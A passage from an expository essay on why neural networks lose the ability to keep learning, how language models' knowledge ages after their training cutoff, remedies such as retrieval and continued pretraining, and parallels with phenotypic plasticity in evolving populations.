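A second test ruled out forgetting as the explanation. The network learned to recognize five classes of small photographs, then ten, and so on up to 100, while still training on the old classes. At each stage, Dohare and colleagues compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped at first, but the advantage disappeared after 40 classes, and at 100 classes the experienced network's accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh one's.

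The most severe failure was in a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by trial and error. When the friction of the floor changed every two million steps, the standard learning algorithm did worse after each change. Even with constant friction, the robot improved for about three million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million it failed in every attempt. A robot's data depend on its own behaviour, so they can change as it learns even if the environment stays the same.

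### What goes wrong inside the network

The learning algorithm is the same at the 2,000th task as at the first, so the difference must come from what the network carries over from earlier training. Researchers have proposed four main causes.

Some units become inactive. The most common type of unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If its input is negative for every example, the slope of the error with respect to its incoming weights is also zero, so gradient descent never changes them. In a test with 800 tasks, each scrambling the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way, up to a quarter of the units became inactive at one learning rate, which left the network fewer units to learn the next task.

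Weights also tend to grow during training. Dohare and colleagues link large weights to an error surface that is much steeper in some directions than in others. The steepest direction, with curvature μ_max, limits the learning rate to 1/(2μ_max), so the response rate in the shallowest direction, with curvature μ, is at most μ/(2μ_max). If μ_max/μ rises from 10 to 1,000, this maximum falls from 0.05 to 0.0005, and the delay behind a steady trend grows from 20 updates to 2,000.

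Growing weights cause a different problem in networks that rescale each layer's signals to a standard size. Doubling the weights leaves the output unchanged, but it halves the gradient and doubles the distance the weights must move to change the output by the same amount. So under plain gradient descent, the effective learning rate falls to a quarter of what it was.

Training can also flatten the error surface in many directions, which Liu and Mou describe as a loss of curvature. In a direction where μ is close to zero, s is too, and the network can't move towards a new optimum that lies that way. Units can also become copies of one another, which is a related symptom. Researchers measure this with the effective rank, roughly the number of independent signals in a layer. Two equally strong signals give an effective rank of 2, but if one accounts for 90% of the total strength, the effective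 rank is only 1.4.

The fourth proposed cause is stale information in the optimizer. Adam, for example, sets its step sizes from the size of past gradients, averaged over a long period. When a new task produces large gradients, that average still reflects the small gradients at the end of the old task. With Adam's usual settings, steps can briefly grow to more than six times their normal size, large enough to push units into their inactive range. In the test with scrambled digits, about 60% of the units died under Adam.

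None of these causes explains every case. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, made loss of plasticity worse in Dohare and colleagues' tests, although dead units, weight size and effective rank were similar to those in ordinary training. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) proved in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that a network can look healthy by such measures and still be unable to learn. In one of their constructions with 100 possible inputs, the hidden layer has an effective rank of 98, but no unit responds to the two inputs for which the correct output isn't zero. The output weights also start at zero, so every gradient is zero and the network never improves.

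Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this example is artificial, but it shows that the ability to learn depends on the next task as well as on the network. They propose measuring the strength and consistency of the gradients on the new task. In two standard tests, this was more reliable than measures that ignore the correct outputs at predicting which networks would learn best.

### When tasks change gradually

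In most of these experiments, one task abruptly replaces another. Liu and Mou used the same tasks but made the transitions gradual, usually in 50 small steps. In some tests they blended the old inputs or labels into the new ones. In others they trained on examples from both tasks and slowly raised the share from the new one. They tested four kinds of task.

| Task | Abrupt transitions | Gradual transitions |
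|---|---|---|
| Memorize random labels for images | With handwritten digits, training accuracy falls from 100% to guessing after 50 tasks | Accuracy stays high, with a minor loss after task 35 |
| Recognize characters with scrambled pixels | Test accuracy falls by about 10% over 100 tasks | Highest test accuracy of all methods at the 100th task |
| Memorize random pairs of texts | Training score declines | Training score largely preserved |
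| Learn a cipher based on pairs of letters | Test score falls to 20% after 50 tasks | Test score stays high |

Networks also kept learning better when tasks changed in smaller steps. With random labels for digits, accuracy dropped sharply after 20 tasks when each transition happened at once. Splitting each transition into two steps helped somewhat, and splitting it into 50 kept accuracy nearly perfect. Smaller steps left fewer units inactive and kept the error surface less steep.

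Liu and Mou explain this with a moving basin. Suppose the network has settled near an optimum θ, at the bottom of a bowl-shaped region of the error surface with radius R. A small change of task shifts the optimum by at most a fraction ε of its distance from zero, |θ|, and shrinks the basin to no less than R(1 − ε). If the network was within c(1 − ε) of the old optimum, it is still inside the basin as long as

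c(1 − ε) + ε|θ| ≤ R(1 − ε).

With R = 1, c = 0.5 and |θ| = 9.5, the largest safe ε is 0.05. The optimum then moves by at most 0.475, and gradient descent returns the network to the bottom of the basin before the next small change. A single change with ε = 0.5 could move the optimum by 4.75, far outside the basin, and leave the network stuck in a poor local minimum. The basin plays a role similar to that of the distance w in the model of an evolutionary tipping point. Beyond w, selection weakens and a population may never catch up.

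The theorem assumes that each new error surface is a slightly stretched or rotated copy of the last, so the new optimum is always as good as the old one. The random relabelling in the experiments is not guaranteed to change the surface in this way. The theorem also assumes that the network has time to settle between changes. In the worst case, the basin shrinks a little with each change, so the safe steps become smaller.

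Some of the benefit of blending labels may come from unlearning the old labels rather than from the slower pace. Halfway through each transition, the target for every image assigns equal probability to all the classes, so the network unlearns the old labels before it learns the new ones. Mixing old and new examples, which doesn't have this confound, also preserved the ability to learn.

The results suggest that the problem is less severe than earlier benchmarks indicate for applications where the world changes gradually. The benchmarks reassign every label at once, whereas a word, for example, usually acquires a new meaning while the old one is still in use. But Liu and Mou's experiments ran for at most 100 tasks, compared with thousands in Dohare and colleagues' work, so gradual change may only delay the loss of the ability to learn.

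Networks can lose the ability to learn even when change is slow. In another of Dohare and colleagues' tests, the correct relation between inputs and outputs was fixed, and the only drift was an occasional flip of one input bit. The network was too simple to represent the relation, so its best approximation kept changing. Over three million examples, its error first fell and then rose at every learning rate and with all six types of unit tested. With ReLUs, it ended no better than a linear model. However, the network had only five hidden units, and small networks are the most prone to loss of plasticity.

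Some changes are abrupt, as when a company moves a robot to a new site. In such cases, Liu and Mou suggest simulating a gradual transition by mixing old and new training data. This requires stored data from the old task, and the network spends part of its training on conditions it no longer faces. The engineer accepts a temporary lag to keep the network able to learn later.

### Remedies and their costs

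Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces the least useful units with new random ones. It scores each unit by its average activity times the total size of its outgoing weights. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it doesn't disturb what the network already does, and it can't be replaced until it has had time to become useful. In the test with 100 classes, continual backpropagation replaced roughly one unit per 200 updates in a layer of 512 and eliminated the loss of plasticity.

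Resetting a unit discards whatever it had learned, which the network may need again if old conditions return. The method also needs a good measure of each unit's usefulness, and resetting dead units does little in networks whose units rarely die completely. In Liu and Mou's language tasks, a similar method called ReDo failed to preserve the ability to learn.

One newer variant, in Kong's *Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning* (2026), adds random units over time and, at the start of each task, removes units that appear dead. These networks kept learning while staying almost the same size. Another variant, in *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), keeps the existing units and shifts their inputs so that none is active too rarely or too often.

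A simpler approach is to pull all the weights towards zero or towards their starting values at every update. Pulling them towards zero kept the network improving for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. It helped less on the scrambled digits, because units continued to die. A method called Shrink and Perturb, which also adds small random changes to the weights, prevented nearly all of the loss of learning ability on the digits, but only with the right amount of noise.

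The pull also keeps the learner from reaching its optimum. In the simple tracker, suppose a pull of strength λ draws the state towards a starting value x_0. If the optimum stands still, the tracker settles where the two forces balance:

x = (μθ + λx_0)/(μ + λ).

It stops short of the optimum θ by a fraction λ/(μ + λ) of the distance between θ and x_0. If λ is 1% of μ, the shortfall is about 1% of that distance, which is small at first but keeps growing if the optimum keeps moving away from x_0. For the simulated ant, a pull towards zero made the weights so small that the robot could not settle on a good gait.

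Two methods from 2026 keep each layer close to a map that preserves length, instead of controlling the size of its weights. Signals then neither grow nor shrink as they pass through. If ten layers in a row each double signals in one direction and halve them in another, the first signal ends up 1,024 times as strong as it started and the second 1/1,024 as strong. Gradients pass back through the same layers, so the network learns quickly in some directions and hardly at all in others. A weight matrix W avoids this distortion if WᵀW = I, which means all its stretching factors, or singular values, equal 1.

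Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, use an optimizer called AdamO to push networks steadily towards this condition. AdamO penalizes the sum of (σ² − 1)² over all singular values σ, and keeps this penalty out of Adam's running averages. The penalty can also revive dead units because it pushes the units' weight vectors to stay at right angles to one another. When the vectors of active units move, those of dead units have to turn as well, and the dead units may start responding to inputs again.

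In the longest test, an agent cycled through four miniature Atari games 20 times, playing each game for 15 million steps per cycle. The standard learner gradually lost the ability to learn the games, while AdamO performed consistently throughout. AdamO added a few percent to training time and 4–5% to memory use. Too strong a penalty interferes with learning the task, so engineers still need to tune its strength.

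Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, apply the same condition only when new data arrive. Their method replaces each weight matrix with the closest length-preserving one,

W(WᵀW)^(−1/2),

which changes the singular values to 1 and keeps the directions. A fast approximation adds less than 1% to training time. In one image test, networks trained on 10% of the data before receiving the rest. FIRE did better than every rival in two of three combinations of network and dataset, and came second to another reset method in the third. Methods that reset single units did poorly overall, perhaps because they help a network fit its training data more than they help it generalize.

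FIRE changes what the network computes, so the network has to recover some of its old knowledge by retraining. Han, Park and colleagues assume throughout that the old data are still available, and they name this as their main limitation. The method would be riskier for a learner that sees each example once and cannot store it.

A network that has stopped learning resembles a population that has run out of genetic variance. In Frank's equation, the force f towards better performance remains, but M, which converts that force into change, has shrunk. Adaptation itself can use up variety in both cases, since selection removes variants and training moves units away from their diverse random starting values. New random variation restores the ability to adapt, and Dohare and colleagues compare their replacement of units to variation and selection in evolution. But plain gradient descent has no equivalent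 of mutation, which keeps supplying a population with some new variance, and a dead unit may never recover. An engineer can, however, reset a network or return to an earlier copy, whereas a population that can't respond may die out.

### Evidence from language models

Most of these experiments used small networks and artificial tasks. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested GPT-style language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, to measure how quickly it could learn a new language.

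Training on other languages at first helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but all of them eventually got worse at it. For the two smallest, the decline began right after the first cycle, while the 83-million-parameter model improved until the seventh. The effect was small enough that differences between the training languages often hid it. From these results, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimated when the decline begins:

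T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83,

where T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula puts the onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and at about 9 trillion for one with seven billion.

These experiments also help identify the causes. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimizer at the start of every block, so stale optimizer state cannot explain the decline. Inactive units accumulated in some models, making up more than 95% of one layer in the 53-million-parameter model. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most ability to learn, the share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while learning kept getting worse.

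Three of the smaller models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, without abrupt changes, and their ability to learn also declined. The 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens of the mixture to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at the first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. This fits Liu and Mou's finding that abrupt change makes the problem worse, but removing the abrupt changes only delayed the decline.

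Results from larger models are less direct. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained saved versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens then scored more than 2% worse on several standard tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers saw no such effect in seven-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Both results agree with the formula.

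However, Springer and colleagues attribute the drop to models becoming more fragile the longer they train, so that a change of a given size does more damage to what they already know. Much of the drop may therefore be forgetting rather than an inability to learn. But the longer-trained model was also up to 3% worse at following instructions, the skill it had just been taught.

According to the formula, an eight-billion-parameter model would start losing its ability to learn after about 10 trillion training tokens, and Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion. If the formula holds at that size, some widely used models had already begun to decline when they were released. But this is a long extrapolation, because the largest model used to derive the formula had 314 million parameters. Fine-tuning such a model on a few new tasks may also reveal little of the decline. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual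 Learning* (2026), later tasks in a controlled sequence were only mildly harder to fit.

Developers may be able to delay the decline by adjusting one training setting. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that language models gain more from later fine-tuning when weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, is stronger during the first stage of training. The setting that gives the best model after that stage does not always leave it most able to learn afterwards, so a developer who expects to keep updating a model may have to accept a slightly worse one at the start.

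## Language models in a world that moves on after training

Even a neural network that can still learn falls behind if nobody trains it. Developers usually train a large language model, deploy it with fixed weights and later replace it with a successor. Between releases the response rate is zero, so the lag grows until a new model removes part of it in one step.

### The age of a model's knowledge

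A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Suppose the cutoff precedes the release by a months and the model serves for r months. Its newest knowledge is then a months old on the first day of service and a + r months old on the last. The age rises steadily in between, so the average is

a + r/2.

Releasing a model one month sooner after its cutoff lowers this average by a month. Replacing models one month sooner lowers it by half a month, but only if each successor has the same a.

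OpenAI's recent model GPT-6 Astra has a cutoff of 30 April 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*, developer page). OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*) and released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). So the time from cutoff to release, a, is 4.1 months, the time from release to successor, r, is 2.5 months, and the average age, a + r/2, is 5.4 months.

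The dates for two Anthropic models come from the company's model pages, *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, and from its announcement of the next version, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic gives only the month of each cutoff, so the table counts from the end of that month.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Months from cutoff to release, a | Months until successor, r | Average age in months |
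|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 5.4 |

A new release updates a model's knowledge only as far as it moves the training cutoff. Claude Fable 5.1 moved the cutoff by five months, so the age of the newest knowledge fell from 7.0 months to 2.1 on the day of the change. GPT-6.2 Astra has a cutoff of 18 May 2026, according to the software directory TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. If that date is right, the cutoff moved by only 18 days, although the model was released 75 days after its OpenAI predecessor. Its newest knowledge was therefore 6.0 months old at release, older than its predecessor's was on average.

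Many customers also keep using a model after its successor appears, for instance because they have built software around it. Anthropic has committed to offering Claude Fable 5 until at least 9 June 2027. A customer who uses it for that whole year has r = 12 and an average age of 10.2 months, and by the end the model's newest knowledge is 16 months old. If the loss grows with the square of the lag, as it does near an optimum, it depends on the average squared age,

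(a + r/2)² + r²/12.

The second term is small for a model that serves for three months, but it adds about 11% to the loss for the customer who stays a year.

The formula gives the age of a model's newest knowledge, but most of what the model learned is older. Developers collect text written over many years, and people have had little time to write about events from the last months before the cutoff. Cheng and colleagues, cited in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026), found that the effective cutoffs of deployed models are often earlier than the stated ones.

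### How the web's text drifts

How much worse a language model performs as it ages depends on how fast language and its subjects change. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) examined three large collections of web text that developers use for training, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. In all three, documents became longer and easier to compress, and the mix of topics and parts of speech moved further from its 2013 starting point almost every year.

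To compare meanings, the study used a model that converts each document into a point in space, with similar documents close together. From year to year, the centre of the documents moved steadily away from its 2013 position. Over the whole period, one collection shifted by as much as the 2013 distance between two of the collections that different teams had filtered by different methods.

Some of this drift comes from how the text is gathered. The sharpest change was in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, began to cover many more websites. Drift affects a model trained on the archive whatever the cause, but the language of the model's users may have changed less than the archive did.

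Thomas and colleagues then trained a separate small model, with 411 million parameters, on each year of each collection. They tested every model on every year and calculated its excess loss,

ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t),

where L(s,t) is the prediction error on text from year t of a model trained on year s. (Here s is a year, not the response rate.) Subtracting L(t,t), the error of the model trained on the test year itself, removes the effect of some years' text being harder to predict than others'.

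The excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test. It was also larger when the test text was newer than the training text, as is always the case for deployed models, than when the test text was older. A likely reason is that later writing still discusses earlier events and uses most of the earlier vocabulary, while earlier writing contains nothing about what came later.

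### Old test scores go out of date too

Developers usually rely on a model's scores on existing tests to predict how well it will do next year. Thomas and colleagues checked how well such scores predict later ones. They ran 19 openly available models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately, on 12 collections of dated tasks. The tasks included classifying patents, matching legal citations, answering biomedical questions and identifying the causes of software vulnerabilities. For each model and task, they used scores on earlier material to forecast the score on the next year's or month's material.

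| Forecast | Average error, next year (percentage points) | Average error, next month (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2, a neural forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Simple exponential smoothing is the simple tracker applied to test scores. It beats copying the latest score for monthly figures but not for yearly ones. The trade-off between lag and noise would suggest this, since monthly figures depend on fewer examples and are noisier.

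Errors of two or three points are small, but they can lead to the wrong choice of model. When the task was classifying scientific papers by subject from their titles, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest long-run average in all 11 forecast years. However, a version of Qwen3-32B was the best of the 19 models in ten of those years.

Scores also change faster on some tests. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems that grows every month, the average of earlier scores differed from the next month's score by 15 points, while the latest score differed from it by 8.5.

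Models do not always do worse on newer material. Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without web access or other tools. Using passages from papers published from 2012 to 2025, they found that both versions were worse at identifying the cited article when the paper was more recent. But both were better at answering questions about more recent news, in a test covering 2007 to 2020.

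The second trend can't be an effect of the cutoff, since all the news was years old when OpenAI trained the models. Perhaps the web contains more text about the events of 2020 than about those of 2007. The citation task may also have become harder for reasons unrelated to the models' age. The model has to choose among all the papers that an article cites, so longer reference lists would lower its score. A trend in scores over time can therefore reflect both the model's lag and changes in the task's difficulty.

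### Why tests disagree about the cutoff

A more direct test compares how well a model answers questions about material from before and after its training cutoff. Some researchers have found a clear drop after the cutoff, and others have found none. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) reports both results from the same physics and mathematics papers, published between May 2023 and June 2025.

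For the first kind of question, the researchers had a language model turn theorems from the papers into 1,643 problems that take at least five steps to solve. Eight models from four developers did no worse on problems from after their cutoffs, and their accuracy was on average 2.2 percentage points higher (95% interval 0.6 to 3.8). For the second kind, they blanked out important terms in the papers' abstracts and asked models to fill them in. Accuracy fell after the cutoff by 0.7 to 2.3 points in three models, and by 3.5 to 5.3 points in three others on a similar set of papers from an earlier benchmark.

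A model that has read a paper's abstract can answer fill-in questions about it partly from memory, but the composed problems take several steps and require mathematics that the model could have learned from thousands of other texts. Zhang and colleagues supported this explanation with OLMo2-7B, a model whose training data are public. For 40 papers in those data, they estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first for 78% of the fill-in questions but only 18% of the composed problems.

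A test on which scores don't drop after the cutoff is therefore weak evidence that a model is up to date, because it may test a skill that goes out of date slowly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent papers may include more trivial results, which make for easier problems, so the small rise in scores after the cutoff doesn't mean that models do better on unseen material.

Rewording a question does less to hide the drop when the answer depends on a particular event. Zhang and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions about dated news items on Wikipedia and had a language model rephrase them. Rephrasing reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop after the cutoff from 7.6 points to 5.0. It changed GPT-4's drop of 1.0 points to a rise of 2.8, so the result varies considerably between models.

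### Looking up the answer

The quickest way to update a model is to give it current documents along with the question, without changing its weights. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and a web search is one form of it. Changes in the world then become part of the model's input, as a carbon dioxide reading does for a weather model. When a company replaces its chief executive, the correct answer to "Who runs this company?" changes, but the model's task of finding the name in an up-to-date article stays the same.

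Liu, Cao and Li (*RAG or Learning?*, 2026) compared retrieval with several ways of changing a model's weights. They collected dated facts from 2024 and 2025 in ten areas, such as company leadership and sports transfers, and wrote questions about them. Some questions concerned a single date, and others required combining facts from several dates or about several subjects. A separate set concerned facts from before 2024. All the models they tested had cutoffs in 2023. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of these models.

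| Model and method | Before 2024 | One date, 2024–25 | Several dates | Several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no update | 46 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the new facts | 35 | 71 | 4 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain retrieval | 11 | 80 | 40 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval with a timeline | 50 | 92 | 64 | 61 |
| GPT-4o, no update | 61 | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, plain retrieval | 10 | 87 | 50 | 25 |
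| GPT-4o, retrieval with a timeline | 64 | 96 | 67 | 71 |

Plain retrieval supplied most of the missing single facts and did slightly better than fine-tuning. ROME and MEMIT, which edit the weights associated with individual facts, lowered Llama's score on new facts from 11% to 3% and 8%, respectively, and its score on old facts from 46% to 11% and 25%.

Retrieval also made both models much worse at questions about the years before 2024. The store of documents contained only facts from 2024 and 2025, so a question about 2014 retrieved passages from the wrong decade, and the models relied on them instead of what they had learned in training. A search of the whole web would also find older pages, so the size of this drop is a poor guide to ordinary web search. But it shows that retrieved text can replace a correct answer the model would otherwise have given.

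Liu and colleagues' own method, Chronos (unrelated to the forecasting model Chronos-2), avoids most of these errors. It ranks each stored fact by

α · similarity + (1 − α) · exp(−Δ/τ),

where α sets the balance between the two terms, Δ is the time between the fact and the period the question asks about, and τ sets how quickly relevance fades. It then has the model add relevant older events from memory and arranges everything on a timeline. Without the step that adds older events, GPT-4o's score on questions about the years before 2024 fell from 64% to 6%.

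One example in the benchmark is the question of who was the world's richest person on 20 August 2025. The fact closest in date is that Larry Ellison took first place on 10 September, 21 days later. The correct answer, Elon Musk, depends on a fact from June 2024, more than 14 months earlier, because nobody had overtaken him in between. Ranking facts only by how close they are in date would favour the wrong one. The model has to put the changes in order and work out which one still applied.

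The models in this study were old by the time it appeared. The newest, a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which can search repeatedly and reason about what they find. These newer models would probably make fewer mistakes ordering events, so the low scores on questions about several dates or subjects are poor evidence about current models. The low scores without any update are more likely to apply to them, since even a better model can't recall events from after its training data ends.

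### Training on newer text

Developers can also update a model through continued pretraining, which extends its original training with text from after its cutoff. Öncel and colleagues did this once for each of six open models with one to eight billion parameters, in most cases using educational web pages collected between March 2024 and June 2025. They then asked the models true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about news from before and after each model's original cutoff.

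Five of the six models improved on the later news. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.043, and OLMo2-7B gained the most, 0.09. Scores on the earlier news rose too, by 0.027 on average. The update used 6 billion tokens, about 1/2,500 of what Llama-3.1-8B was originally trained on, and ran on one machine with eight processors. Every model's average score on 13 tests of general ability stayed within 0.01 of its original value.

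Many individual answers changed in ways these averages don't show. On true-or-false questions about later news, 25% of OLMo2-7B's answers went from wrong to right and 13% went from right to wrong, a net gain of 12 points. Across all their training runs, Öncel and colleagues found that models lost about 0.6 previously correct answers for each additional one they gained. Some of these changes may be guesses that came out differently, since random guessing gets half of true-or-false questions right. On multiple-choice questions, the same model gained 12% and lost 6%.

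Forgetting was limited partly because the new data contained so much old material. Only 30–40% of the web addresses in each crawl were new, and the rest had been crawled before, so the models were trained again on old material while they learned the new. Öncel and colleagues argue that developers would face the same overlap in practice, so the result applies to updates from broad web crawls, but not to updates from entirely new documents.

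The learning rate involved another trade-off. The models learned little from small steps, while large steps erased nearly as much as they added, or more. In Gemma-3-1B, recall of the news peaked at a rate of about 0.00003, but scores on general tests kept rising up to a rate ten times higher.

Models that had already trained on more text per parameter generally gained less, which might be an early sign of loss of plasticity. But there were only six models, they differed in other ways, and Llama-3.1-8B did not fit the pattern. A single update also can't show what happens after many. TiC-LM, a 2025 benchmark by Jeffrey Li and colleagues, tests repeated updates by continuing training through 114 successive web crawls. According to Thomas and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that replaying older data can help models retain what they know, and that the best balance of old and new text depends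 on the subject.

Retrieval raised Llama's accuracy on single facts from 11% to 80%, a much larger gain than continued pretraining produced, but the two studies are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues gave their models the same facts that they later asked about, and fine-tuning Llama on those facts also raised its accuracy, to 71%. In Öncel and colleagues' main test, only about 1% of the questions came from articles in the training text, so the models had to learn the news from other text about it.

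### Starting again from scratch

Full retraining is the most expensive remedy. The developer starts with fresh weights, which avoids the losses that repeated updates can cause, and can choose the training data freely. OpenAI seems to have done this with GPT-6 Astra. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as neither a modification nor a fine-tuned version of an earlier model.

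Even then, the developer has to decide how far back the data should go, which is again the problem of the best window. Thomas and colleagues trained models on either all web text up to a given year or only the last five years of it. The five-year models were usually better at predicting the next year's web text and medical abstracts, but there was no clear difference for scientific preprints. Testing both versions on the most recent year's text identified the better one for the following year in 97% of cases. For general web text, testing on five-year-old material identified it only 51% of the time, which is about chance. Newer text also has drawbacks, since a growing share of it is machine-written.

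The leading models of late 2026 combine frequent releases with search. OpenAI and Anthropic replaced each of the three models in the first table after two to three months. Anthropic warns in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that its models may give inaccurate answers about events after their cutoffs. GPT-6 Astra can use web search, according to *Sekilas tentang GPT-6 Astra*, a description of the model by the reseller CometAPI. When a model does search, the average age of 5.4 months matters much less for a question about yesterday's election.

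### What a search may not supply

Search works best when the model lacks a fact, someone has written it down, and the question clearly calls for current information. A question about today's exchange rate meets all three conditions. But when a user asks for a short program, the model may write it for an old version of a software library. Documentation for the new version is online, but nothing in the request indicates that the library has changed, so the model may never look for it.

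Changes in meaning cause the same problem. If a word has acquired a new sense since the cutoff, a model may interpret the question in the old sense and search for the wrong thing. A dictionary entry would correct the mistake, but the model would look the word up only if something indicated that its first reading might be wrong.

Other changes are spread over thousands of examples, and no single document describes them. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to classify software vulnerabilities by cause. They used a fixed number of expert-labelled cases, drawn either from all earlier years or from the latest year only. Training on the latest year's cases gave better results in every year and at every sample size they tried, by 2.6 percentage points on average. Presumably the mix of vulnerabilities had changed, or the way experts described and labelled them. A model can learn such changes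 from recent examples, but they would be hard to find by searching for a single fact.

Forecasting the news may also depend on this kind of background knowledge. Öncel and colleagues took their main questions from Daily Oracle, a benchmark generated from each day's news. They report that Dai and colleagues, who created it, found that models' accuracy declined substantially between 2020 and 2024, and faster after their training cutoff. The decline persisted when the models could retrieve articles. Those articles may have described the situation without giving the outcome, so the models would still have had to predict it using older training data.

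Continued training is better suited to such gradual changes because it adjusts the weights that determine how a model interprets any input. It is slower than search and less precise about individual facts, so the two remedies complement each other. How much recent text helps also depends on the field. When Thomas and colleagues continued training on text from a single year, using the latest year always prepared the model best for the next year's medical abstracts, but for scientific preprints it did so in only 12 of 18 cases.

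## Quick responses that rely on old cues

A language model that searches the web can answer a question about today's news without any change to its weights. Many organisms can also adjust to this year's conditions without any change to their genes. A great tit lays earlier in a warm spring than in a cold one. Her response to temperature evolved over many generations, but it lets her adjust within a single season.

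This is phenotypic plasticity, and biologists call the rule that links the environment to the trait a reaction norm. Plasticity works fastest for traits that an individual can change repeatedly. *Climate change and timing of avian breeding and migration* contrasts breeding dates, which can vary by weeks from year to year, with body measurements that depend on conditions during growth and then stay fixed.

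Vedder, Bouwhuis and Sheldon (2013), in *Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity*, measured how laying dates changed with spring temperature in 1,874 female great tits that bred at least twice in Wytham Woods, near Oxford. On average, the same female laid about five days earlier for each degree warmer the spring was. Her genes were the same every year, so evolution can't explain the difference.

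Learning within a lifetime is even more flexible. Selection supplies the ability to learn and some inborn rewards, such as a sweet taste, and the individual learns the rest. Kopp and Matuszewski describe how learning can keep a population alive in a new environment until it adapts genetically, which biologists call the Baldwin effect.

### How much a quick response adds

Chevin and colleagues added phenotypic plasticity to the moving-optimum model. Suppose the temperature rises by η degrees a year (η is not a learning rate here). For each degree, the optimum moves by B trait units, and every individual's trait shifts by b units without any genetic change. Evolution then has to cover only the difference, which over a generation of T years is |B − b|ηT. Setting this equal to k_c gives the fastest warming the population can follow:

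η_c = σ_g² √(2γr_max/T) / |B − b|.

When b = 0, this formula is the same as Murray and colleagues' formula for laying dates, except that it omits their factor of ½. In the moving-optimum model's notation, γ equals 1/(V_s + σ_g²), but r_max is now the growth rate per year instead of per generation. The table uses values from one of the paper's examples: σ_g² = 0.5, γ = 1/51, r_max = 0.14, T = 1 and B = 2.

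| Response per degree, b | Effect on the trait | Critical warming per year, no cost | Critical warming per year, response costs half of r_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No response | 0.019 | – |
| 1 | Covers half the optimum's movement | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| 1.5 | Covers three quarters | 0.074 | 0.052 |
| 3 | Overshoots by half | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| −1 | Moves the wrong way | 0.012 | 0.009 |

A quick response that covers half the optimum's movement doubles the critical rate, the fastest environmental change the population can survive. It also slows genetic change by weakening selection on the trait, but the population still benefits because it lags less far behind the optimum. A response that is too strong or too weak leaves a gap between the trait and its optimum.

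Building and running the machinery that senses the environment and adjusts the trait lowers r_max, and the critical rate depends on the square root of r_max. If the response covers a share p of the optimum's movement and uses up a share c of r_max, it multiplies the critical rate by √(1 − c)/(1 − p). The response therefore raises the critical rate as long as c is less than p(2 − p). That limit is 75% of r_max for a response that covers half the movement, and 19% for one that covers a tenth. Chevin and colleagues cite a review which found that such reductions in fitness may be widespread but small.

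Limits on the response may matter more than the reduction in fitness it causes. In the model, each extra degree shifts the trait by the same amount, but most traits can't shift indefinitely. A population with b = 1 can follow warming of 0.03 degrees a year. Once its response reaches a physical limit, its critical rate drops to 0.019 degrees a year, and the same warming will eventually drive it extinct.

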